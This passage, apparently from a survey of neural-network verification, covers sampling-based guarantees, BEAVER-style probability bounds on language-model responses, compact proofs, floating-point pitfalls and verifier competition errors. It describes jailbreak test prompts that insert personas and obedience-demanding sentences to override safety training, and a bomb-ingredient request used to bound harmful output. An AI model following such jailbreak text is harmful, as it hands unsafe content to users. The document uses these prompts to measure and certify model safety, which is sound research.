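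An engineer who wants the certified behaviour must therefore deploy g, which runs f many times for every prediction. Because the number of runs is finite, the result may also be the wrong class or no clear winner. The Euclidean robustness of g is useful if the task tolerates the extra computation and these failures, but it cannot replace a proof about a controller that uses f directly.

### Conformal verification for large inputs

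NNV and its Python successor n2v, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, offer a sampling mode for networks that are too large for them to verify by proof. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation this mode needs grows with the time it takes to run the network, whatever its architecture. The mode relies on conformal inference, which uses the ranking of past errors to bound the next one.

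Suppose you run the example network on 8,000 random inputs from the square and take the second-highest output, typically about 1.999, as a limit. This limit would cover less than 99.9% of the square only if at most one of the 8,000 inputs had an output in the top 0.1%, when you would expect eight. The probability of that is 0.3%, so you can state with 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of the square has outputs no higher than the limit. The limit is much tighter than the proven limit of 3 from linear bounds, but it doesn't hold for every input, because the true maximum is 2.

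*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to segmentation networks, which label every pixel in an image. Its network for street scenes takes about 2.1 million input numbers and returns 8.3 million scores. If each score had a separate guarantee with a 0.1% chance of failure, combining them would guarantee nothing useful. The method therefore reduces each run to one number, the largest error in any score after scaling, so that a single guarantee covers all the scores.

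Bounding every score by a separate interval would still leave a very loose box. An earlier method, from *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025), trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, computed the small network's possible outputs with NNV, and widened the result to allow for imitation errors. Hashemi and colleagues found that this failed when many pixels could change, because NNV ran out of time or memory. Their replacement needs no second network:

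1. Run the network on about 4,000 random changes to the image, compress the outputs to their main directions of variation, and form the smallest convex region that contains them.
2. Run it on another 8,000 random changes and measure how far each output lies from its projection onto this region.
3. Widen the region by the second-largest of these errors.

A pixel counts as robust if its original label scores higher than any other label throughout the widened region. The guarantee has the same form as in the example, with 99.7% confidence in a coverage of 99.9%.

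| Images | Parameters | Input numbers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes | 12.5 million | 2,073,600 | 18.3 minutes |

The street-scene images have almost 14 times as many input numbers as the VGG-16 images. But the guarantee assumes that Hashemi and colleagues' "darkening adversary", which darkens bright pixels, acts at random. An attacker who chooses how much to darken each pixel can pick a change from the 0.1% that the guarantee doesn't cover.

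Ladner and colleagues say NNV's conformal mode offers only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, also returns "holds" based on sampled outputs, after an optimiser has searched for the highest and lowest ones. Its developer calls those results "high-confidence but unsound", and they have no stated error probability.

### What "99.9% confidence" covers

A confidence level describes the sampling procedure. At a 99.9% level, repeating the procedure a thousand times with fresh samples would produce at most one false statement on average. The level does not mean that the network is safe with a probability of 99.9%, or that 99.9% of inputs comply. For example, ε-ProVe provides 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of each "safe" box complies.

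False statements accumulate when you issue many certificates. If you certify 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence each, up to ten certificates may be false on average. Choosing among networks has a similar effect. If you test 20 networks that all slightly exceed the permitted violation share, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To prevent this, you have to divide the error probability among all the tests in advance, as PROVERO does.

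The guarantee also depends on the distribution of the samples. Millions of samples without a violation guarantee nothing if a faulty sensor later feeds the network only inputs on which it violates the specification. With a smaller shift, the bound may only weaken. If no input becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the violation probability can grow at most tenfold, so a bound of one in a million becomes one in 100,000. That factor of ten needs separate justification, because samples from the old distribution cannot show how far the new one differs.

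Corsi and colleagues tested 25 trained, robot-like agents on a grid for about 120,000 moves each and saw no collisions. A formal search then found that, on average, 0.05% to 0.09% of the inputs it covered could make an agent move into an obstacle. When the agents started near those inputs, 1.1% to 2.1% of runs ended in a collision. Chance cannot plausibly explain the clean test, because if the moves had been independent draws from the inputs the search covered, seeing no collisions would have put the 95% upper limit on the share of unsafe inputs at 0.0025%. The agents probably seldom reached the dangerous states on their own, so the test sampled a different distribution from the one the search covered.

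Even perfect sampling from the right distribution cannot rule out an attack. The 3,072-input classifier would pass any feasible number of random tests, even though an attacker can easily change its label. Sampling can still help rank images by how easy they are to attack, but it does not give a radius within which attacks must fail. Baluta and colleagues searched for the largest change size at which PROVERO certified that very few random changes alter the label. This size correlated strongly, at 0.86 on average, with the size of the smallest change that projected gradient descent needed to alter the label.

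Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but it does provide a certified radius. The certifier generates the noise itself, so the certificate does not depend on how an attacker changes the input.

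## Can a large language model be given such a guarantee?

Researchers can now prove how likely a large language model is to break a given rule in a short response to one specific prompt. Guarantees that cover every prompt are much harder to obtain, and the most detailed examples are for very small models.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one run, called a forward pass, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a response, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws an end marker or the response reaches a length limit.

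Tokens are discrete, so a verifier can't describe a set of prompts by a lower and an upper limit for each token. It could check each prompt separately, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of prompts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens.

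The output is different too, because the same prompt can lead to many responses. The softmax function, which produces the token probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so every text within the length limit is a possible response to every prompt. A model that samples from its full distribution therefore violates "never produces a harmful response" if even one of those texts is harmful. This makes it almost useless to ask whether a harmful response is possible, rather than how probable it is.

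"Harmful" also has no complete formal definition. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an oracle, a fixed program that reads a complete response and returns "pass" or "fail". The oracle can be as simple as a search for forbidden words or as complicated as another neural network, provided it always returns the same result for the same response. The proof is then about the oracle's results, so a harmful response that the oracle passes counts as compliant.

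### BEAVER: exploring the most probable responses first

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path:

P(response) = P(token 1) · P(token 2 after token 1) · P(token 3 after tokens 1 and 2) · …

Adding up the probabilities of all responses that pass the oracle would give the exact probability of compliance. But with 150,000 tokens, a typical vocabulary for current models, and a limit of 32 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ responses. BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues first posted in December 2025 and have since revised, explores only part of the tree:

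1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1 and is unresolved.
2. Pick the most probable unresolved response.
3. If it is complete, run the oracle on it and record the verdict. If it is unfinished, run the model once and replace it with all its one-token extensions.
4. Repeat until no unresolved response has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until a budget of forward passes runs out.

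At any point, the responses fall into three groups whose probabilities add up to 1. If responses with a total probability of 0.60 pass the oracle, 0.25 fail it and 0.15 are unresolved, the probability of compliance is between 0.60 and 0.75. PV, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, computes its interval in the same way, with boxes of inputs in place of unfinished responses. Someone has to justify the input distribution that PV uses, but the model itself defines the distribution of responses to a fixed prompt.

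Wadhwa and colleagues work through an example in which a toy model is asked for a command that lists all files in a folder. The oracle rejects any command that contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the path of the password file. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12 and everything else 0.13. BEAVER therefore extends "ls" first. With a tolerance of 0.08, it stops after eight forward passes and returns the following result.

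| Response | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Passes |
| ls | 0.18 | Passes |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | Passes |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Fails |
| Eight other branches, each at most 0.06 | 0.33 | Unresolved |

The probability of compliance is between 0.58 and 0.91. When no later token can repair a violation, as here, BEAVER can count every response that begins with "rm" or "chmod" as a violation without extending it. This saves three forward passes and lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83.

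Real vocabularies are too large for BEAVER to store every extension, so it keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step and treats the probability of the others as unresolved. This widens the interval slightly but keeps it sound.

The most-probable-first rule is optimal for a verifier that extends one unfinished response per forward pass, because any such verifier must extend every unfinished response whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those. The probabilities of all unfinished responses of a given length add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed it at each length, so checking responses of up to 32 tokens takes fewer than 32,000 forward passes. The model's size affects how much computation each pass takes but not this limit.

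A small tolerance doesn't guarantee a narrow interval, because many improbable responses can have a high total probability. The next table shows this for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 prompts that invite insecure code.

| Tolerance | Average width of interval | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.3 points | 219 |
| 0.001 | 24.7 points | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 15.3 points | 6,126 |

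Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes about five times as many forward passes and narrows the interval by less than 40%. If both trends continued, narrowing the interval to one percentage point would take on the order of 100 million forward passes per prompt.

### Results for five models

The main experiments cover five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, whose weights anyone can download. There are three tasks with 300 prompts each:

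- In the privacy task, the model has to complete a list of names and email addresses. The oracle fails a response that contains any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
- In the code task, the model continues a program at a point where the original author wrote an insecure line. The oracle applies 64 rules for recognising insecure code.
- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence. The oracle is a classifier called Detoxify, and a response fails if any beginning of it scores 0.5 or more for toxicity.

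Every prompt also contains instructions that push the model to misbehave, so the results describe models under attack. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" for a model if the probability of compliance is below 90%, and "safe" otherwise. The table combines the results for the five models, giving 1,500 cases per task. The last column shows how many cases a sampling verifier could not decide. This verifier draws complete responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses drawn.

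| Task | Longest response | Proved risky | Proved safe | Open | Open with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 96 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 889 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 1,172 |

On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many cases risky as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code it proved 1.2 times as many, and on privacy the two were practically equal, although sampling needed 13 times as many passes. Sampling is inefficient here because it generates a full response each time, and a repeated response adds no information.

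The factor of 7.6 reflects the difficulty of reaching certainty more than the difficulty of finding out which models misbehave. The sampling verifier has to be sound, so it may count only the probabilities of responses it has drawn. An ordinary statistical test may count how often violations occur and would settle many of these cases quickly. For Gemma-3-12B on the toxicity task, for example, at least 68% of the responses violate the rule on average. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough for about 78 full responses. If 50 of them are toxic, Hoeffding's inequality rules out a violation probability below 10% with an error probability under 10⁻¹⁹. The sound sampling verifier settled only 52 of Gemma's 300 prompts, while BEAVER proved 281 risky and one safe.

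BEAVER is also better at proving risk than safety. It proved only about 14% of the code and toxicity cases safe. Even a prompt classed as "safe" may lead to a violation in one response out of ten. Proving that the probability of a violation is below one in a million would require resolving almost the entire tree.

A developer can make the tree smaller by changing how the program draws tokens. The experiments use the standard setting, which draws from the model's original probabilities. Many deployed systems favour the likelier tokens and exclude the least likely ones. With one such setting, the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the forward passes per prompt fell from 1,134 to 305. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it allows only one response. With it, no prompt stayed open and 27 passes were enough. Each certificate covers only the setting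 it was computed for, and anyone who has the weights can choose a different one.

Response length is a more serious limit, because the number of branches grows with it, and 32 tokens are about one sentence. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and these chains are far too long to search in full. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains for each prompt and ran BEAVER only on the answers that followed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on the code task, the draft code in 164 chains passed the oracle, but the answer was provably risky after 80 of them. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, so the chain was consistent with the risky answer but did not show the risk.

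BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities. Outsiders can compute them for open-weight models, but for a closed model only the developer can run the verification. These probabilities vary slightly between runs on the same hardware, and two runs with identical settings classified 3 to 6 of 300 prompts differently.

### Searching for rare violations

To prove that a model can misbehave, an engineer needs only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute this bound in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, using the same tree but searching it in a different order. For each prompt, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. The difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets gives a direction associated with harmful text. The search then prioritizes unfinished responses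 that are both probable and strongly aligned with this direction.

The direction is only a guide. A misleading direction can make the bound small but cannot make it false, because the bound adds up the exact probabilities of responses that the oracle has marked as failures.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of nitroglycerin for a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search's best lower bound on the probability of a violation was 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no violation, so its 95% confidence interval ran from zero to about 5%. If a billion users sent this prompt, the bound guarantees at least about 600 failing responses on average. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a similar prompt gave a lower bound of at most 3 in 100 trillion, which proves that a violation is possible but has little practical meaning.

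The bound also depends heavily on the oracle, which fails any response containing one of three chemical names. One failing response lists glyceryl trinitrate as an ingredient of nitroglycerin. These are two names for the same substance, so the response is useless as a recipe, but it counts towards the bound.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 200 cases from the code and toxicity tasks. BEAVER proved 92 cases risky and 43 safe. The other method proved 51 risky and none safe, because it gives only a lower bound on harm, which can't establish safety. However, Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether more than 10% of responses fail, while Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for violations that are millions of times rarer, so the comparison doesn't show which search finds such rare violations first.

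### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A released model receives far more prompts than anyone can verify, so statistical certificates rely on sampling. Chaudhary and colleagues developed such certificates in 2024 for bias and understanding of facts. An engineer describes a distribution of prompts, draws some at random, runs the model on each and computes a confidence interval for the probability of a violation.

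If each prompt produces only one response, the violation probability combines the chance of drawing a given prompt with the chance that the model violates the specification on that prompt. A value of 50% could mean that half the prompts always cause a violation and the rest never do, or that every prompt causes a violation half the time. Wadhwa and colleagues separate the two by running BEAVER on each sampled prompt. The result for each prompt is then proved, and statistics are needed only to generalize from the sample to the whole distribution of prompts.

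Each distribution is built from a set of basic requests and a bank of jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety training. A program takes a persona from the bank, such as a data recovery tool, and inserts at random points sentences that demand obedience. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the resulting privacy prompts are risky for each of the five models. On the toxicity task, the guaranteed minimum is 14% for Qwen3-4B and 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

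These minimums are reliable because they count open prompts as "not risky", but there is no useful maximum where many prompts stay open. On the code task, BEAVER proved 103 of the 300 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B and left 143 open, so the true share of risky prompts in the sample could be from 34% to 82%. The certificate can therefore prove that a model is vulnerable, but a lower minimum doesn't prove that one model is safer than another.

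The sampling was hardly necessary. The three distributions each contain only 4,096 to 10,000 different prompts, and at the average speed reported, BEAVER could verify every prompt in a distribution in one to six hours per model. That would remove the statistical uncertainty, but it would not cover jailbreaks outside the bank, which a real attacker has good reason to write.

### Small models with every input covered

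Some models have few enough inputs to check them all. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) study a small model related to GPT-2 that plans how to manufacture a machine part. Its input describes the part by six features, which allow 7,840 different parts, and its vocabulary has 53 tokens. For each part in the test set, they build a tree of possible plans, cut off tokens with a probability below 0.5%, and count the lost probability as unresolved. They report the share of parts for which the model meets a requirement with at least a given probability.

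The trees show risks that ordinary testing misses. One version of the model produced the correct plan for every test part with greedy decoding, but gave more than 9% of its probability to plans that greedy decoding never selects. A factory that sampled plans from the model would sometimes get one of those.

For larger input sets, a proof needs some knowledge of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) get this knowledge from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network has learned. They trained 151 small models to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has a single layer of attention, which sets how much weight each input number receives.

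The model learned a simple algorithm that gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that receives the most. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. On the input 63, 62, 62, 62, the 63 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 62s share the other 47%, so the model still copies 63.

A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy. Adding a fifth number to the input would require at least 64 times as much computation. The shorter proofs use the algorithm instead. One checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). It assumes the least favourable order and uses these cases to bound the accuracy on all other sequences. The table shows the average result over the 151 models.

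| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Fuller use of the learned algorithm | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with one step of the analysis left out | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third is another 16 times shorter but lowers it by 25 more points. In the last row, a better analysis doubled the proved accuracy with a proof of about the same length, so length alone doesn't determine a proof's strength. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs require a better understanding of the model, and that a more faithful account of the model gives tighter bounds.

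*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs, including later ones by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), as a test of explanations. If researchers have misunderstood the network, they can prove only a weaker bound.

The method becomes weaker as the network grows. Parts of a model that nobody can explain look like noise, and a proof has to assume the worst case, in which all the errors from this noise add up. Suppose ten components each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.3 or less, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. A large language model has far more components, and Gross and colleagues found that worst-case noise can make a bound worthless even when the actual noise is small.

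### Bounding a transformer layer by layer

Bound propagation also works on language models, because a transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A verifier can then bound the output for all embeddings near the original ones. Several recent methods describe this set of embeddings as a zonotope. According to *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1.

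Zonotopes keep track of how values depend on each other. In the example network, each ReLU with an input z between −2 and 2 becomes z/2 + 0.5, plus an error of at most 0.5 in either direction. Adding the two neurons' outputs cancels x2 and leaves x1 + 1, with an error of at most 1. The upper limit on the sum is 3, the same as with linear bounds.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) identify the products in attention as a main reason transformers are so hard to verify. For example, if a lies between −1 and 1, a·a lies between 0 and 1, but a method that doesn't account for both factors being the same gives a range of −1 to 1. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable linear bounds for such products. These improvements matter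 for language models as well as for the vision transformers in the verification competition.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The method checks whether the most probable next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. Bounding all 50,257 scores precisely would take too much computation, so the method computes precise bounds only for the leading candidates and cruder ones for the rest. At one of the tested distances, its results agreed with random tests and attacks on 25 of 50 texts and were too conservative on the other 25.

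*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes. A more basic problem with all these methods is that the certified set doesn't match the texts people write very well. Most points near an embedding don't correspond to any token, so nobody can type them, and a sentence with the same meaning may lie far outside the set. For text classifiers, researchers have built sets that contain all the synonyms of each word, which is closer to what a user might write. But such a set still surrounds one text, and the proof covers one prediction, while a response consists of many predictions that depend on each other.

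### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a model's text does not cover what happens when someone acts on that text. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want guarantees to include these consequences. Their framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. They want the guarantees to be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a disaster.

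Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu shows on a small scale why the world model matters. They added a model of how the two aircraft move and a specification for the distance between them, and so found collisions that proofs about single advisories don't rule out.

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues against the wider programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He points out that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the two. For aircraft, that model is a few equations of motion. The most feared dangers from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, and nobody has an accurate enough model of these or could measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

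The specification raises a similar problem. Suppose an AI system must not help anyone make a dangerous virus. A list of known viruses is easy to check, but it omits new ones. A rule that covers new viruses has to define what makes a genetic sequence dangerous, which depends on how the virus behaves in the body. The oracles in BEAVER avoid this problem by checking only for particular words, code patterns or classifier scores.

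Dalrymple and colleagues state their guarantees relative to the world model, so they do not claim that a proof can be more certain than its assumptions. The model may also express uncertainty. It could, for instance, allow the intruding aircraft to turn in any direction instead of predicting its path. Such a model can be wrong about many details and still include what really happens. As with any relaxation, though, the more behaviour the model allows, the harder it becomes to prove anything useful. This answer is convincing for machines when engineers have measured the relevant physics, but weak for a chatbot that might persuade someone to do harm, because a model broad enough to include every human reaction would rule out almost nothing.

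Results for language models up to 2026 fit this division. BEAVER provides a verifier and a narrow specification but no world model, and its proofs cover responses of about one sentence. Compact proofs cover every input, but the model they apply to compares only four numbers.

A more practical option is to leave the language model unverified and check what it produces. For example, if a language model writes a controller for a drone, a verifier can check the controller, and neither the size of the language model nor the number of possible prompts affects the proof. Engineers must supply a specification and a mathematical model of how the drone flies, but both are much easier to write than a definition of harm.

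## How far can a verifier's verdict be trusted?

If an engineer relies on a verifier to approve a drone controller, a false verdict of "holds" can be as dangerous as a fault in the controller. A verifier can give a false verdict even if its code has no bugs, because many verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, while the drone's onboard computer rounds almost every number it calculates.

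### Exact formulas and rounded arithmetic

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of binary digits. Tsao and Talbot (2026) explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the 32-bit format has 23 bits for a number's digits and the 64-bit format has 52. Neither format can represent simple decimals such as 0.1 or 0.2 exactly, so a program uses the nearest available numbers and rounds again after each operation.

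Rounding can change the verdict on the example network. Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 0.3 when x1 is between 0 and 0.1 and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.2. The second neuron always outputs 0 for these inputs, so y = x1 + x2 and the specification holds in exact arithmetic. But at x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.2, a program that uses 64-bit numbers returns 0.30000000000000004, which is above the limit. With 32-bit numbers, the sum rounds to the same stored value as 0.3, and the specification holds for all these inputs.

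The order in which numbers are added also affects the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while starting with 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6. A neuron may add thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides such sums among many units that work in parallel. The order can therefore differ between devices, and even ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways.

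Rounding can also break properties that seem obvious from a function's formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it returns 1 at x = 16,777,216 but about 0.9999999 at x = 16,777,218, because the computer rounds 1 + x down in the first case and up in the second.

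A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The limits then enclose the exact result, but the deployed network also rounds, so its output may fall slightly outside them. Researchers have proved that this problem affects interval propagation and its variants, and they argue that guarantees for the deployed network are significantly harder to compute. They have also exploited rounding to make every verifier they tested return false verdicts.

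One remedy is to add a safety margin for rounding. Whatever the order of addition, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most

(n − 1) · u · (sum of the absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 numbers, this is about 0.006% of the sum of the absolute values. A verifier would have to include such a margin at every neuron and carry it through all later layers, which loosens the final limits. It would also need to know which number format the deployed network uses.

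For many specifications, the remaining risk is small. Specification A allows outputs up to 2.5, and the example network satisfies it with a margin of 0.5, while the network's rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic stay below a millionth. An engineer needs the proved margin to make this comparison, and a verdict of "holds" alone does not include it.

Speed can conflict with protection against rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. They entered it on a machine with a GPU, so the assurance may not cover all of its competition results.

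Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, 912 pieces of C code ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. Each has a specification and a known verdict, so developers of general software verifiers can test whether their tools handle a network's actual arithmetic correctly.

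### Wrong answers in the competition

The 2026 verification competition provides the broadest recent evidence of verifier errors. Ladner and colleagues report the following counts of incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the regular track.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
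| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, do not appear in the error table.

These counts combine errors of very different severity. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid. Running the network on an invalid counterexample reveals the mistake, but the organisers count a "holds" verdict as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so the table can miss false proofs.

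SobolBox bases its "holds" answers on sampled outputs, not proofs, yet 204 of them counted as correct. If nobody finds a counterexample, such an answer is scored the same as a proof.

The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer discourages guessing but does not rule it out. A correct answer earns ten points, so guessing "holds" gains points on average if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. In practice, a lower success rate is enough, because a wrong guess loses no points if no competitor can disprove it.

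### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance. Suppose the specification requires the example network's output to be at most 2.00005 over the usual square. The network meets this specification, because its largest output there is 2. But at x1 = 1.0001, just outside the square, the output is 2.0002, so the specification appears to fail if the rules accept that point. One tool could then prove the specification while another disproved it, and both would be right under the rules.

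In 2026, the organisers therefore stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. They run each submitted input through the network in a fixed software environment and compare the output with the specification. If the output clearly violates the specification, the counterexample is valid and any tool that returned "holds" loses points.

If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but its answer cannot be used to penalize other tools. In the example, the point (1, 0) gives an output of 2, only 0.00005 below the limit, so one tool could earn ten points for "violated" and another ten for "holds". Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It avoids punishing small differences in arithmetic, and the tolerance no longer causes a true specification to be treated as false when penalties are assigned. Counterexamples very close to the limit may still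 change category in a different software environment.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Most benchmarks cannot expose a false proof on their hardest problems, because nobody knows the right answer. SoundnessBench solves this by planting counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. A verifier that reports "holds" for one of these problems is wrong, even if every other tool agrees.

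Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark to find real bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The benchmark's networks include fully connected, convolutional and transformer models, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. This variety matters because a verifier may handle one kind of layer correctly and another incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues also suggest hiding the planted points from developers, who could otherwise design a tool to look for them.

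The competition has included versions of SoundnessBench since at least 2025. Every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any "holds" as a likely bug. The 2026 version also contains some specifications that are true. However, Ladner and colleagues list using known answers to settle disputes only as an idea for future competitions. So in 2026, a tool could report "holds" on a problem with a planted counterexample without penalty if no competitor found a violation.

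Passing such a test is useful evidence, but it covers only the networks in the benchmark. A bug may appear only with a different type of layer or in a deeper search.

### Vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI

Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. It combines several known methods, including bound propagation and mixed-integer programming, with a search that runs on a graphics processor. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from a person's instructions, so trusting its verdicts now involves trusting AI-written code.

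The error table lists no wrong answers for Vibecheck. It lists 58 for nnenum, an older tool from the same lab, even though nnenum settled fewer than half as many problems. Bak also co-wrote the competition report, but the organisers have published the results and scoring scripts, so others can check them.

There is strong evidence for Vibecheck's counterexamples and weaker evidence for its proofs. The organisers ran the network on the counterexamples, and 1,161 counted as correct. For the 1,947 proofs, the main evidence is that no other tool found a valid counterexample. This evidence is indirect, and it is weakened because several of the leading tools use similar methods and may miss the same counterexamples.

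The evidence for α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs has the same weakness, even though the verifier has years of development behind it. The bugs Zhou and colleagues found show that a long history and expert developers are not enough to make a verifier sound. According to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025), which presents a proof checker, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code. Proving that much heavily optimised code correct would be impractical.

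Who wrote a verifier matters less if others can check its evidence. For a "violated" verdict, the counterexample is that evidence. For "holds", the verifier has to produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a smaller, separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that only the smaller program then needs to be correct. A bug could make Vibecheck produce a bad certificate, but a correct checker would reject it.

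### A certificate for the example network

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced the first method for producing such certificates, building on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem, with a short proof for each final case.

Consider specification A again. A violation would require y to be at least 2.5. Let h1 and h2 be the two neurons' outputs. The following equations describe the network:

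1. x1 + x2 − h1 = 0, if neuron 1 is on
2. x1 − x2 − h2 = 0, if neuron 2 is on
3. h1 + h2 − y = 0, always

For each case, the certificate contains one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and calculates the largest value the left side of the sum can have within the limits on the variables. If this value is below zero, the summed equation cannot hold, so the case contains no violation.

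| Case | Multipliers | Combined equation | Largest left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | 0, 0, 1 | h1 + h2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 1, 0, 1 | x1 + x2 + h2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both on | 1, 1, 1 | 2·x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole square, which they do because every split includes both "on" and "off".

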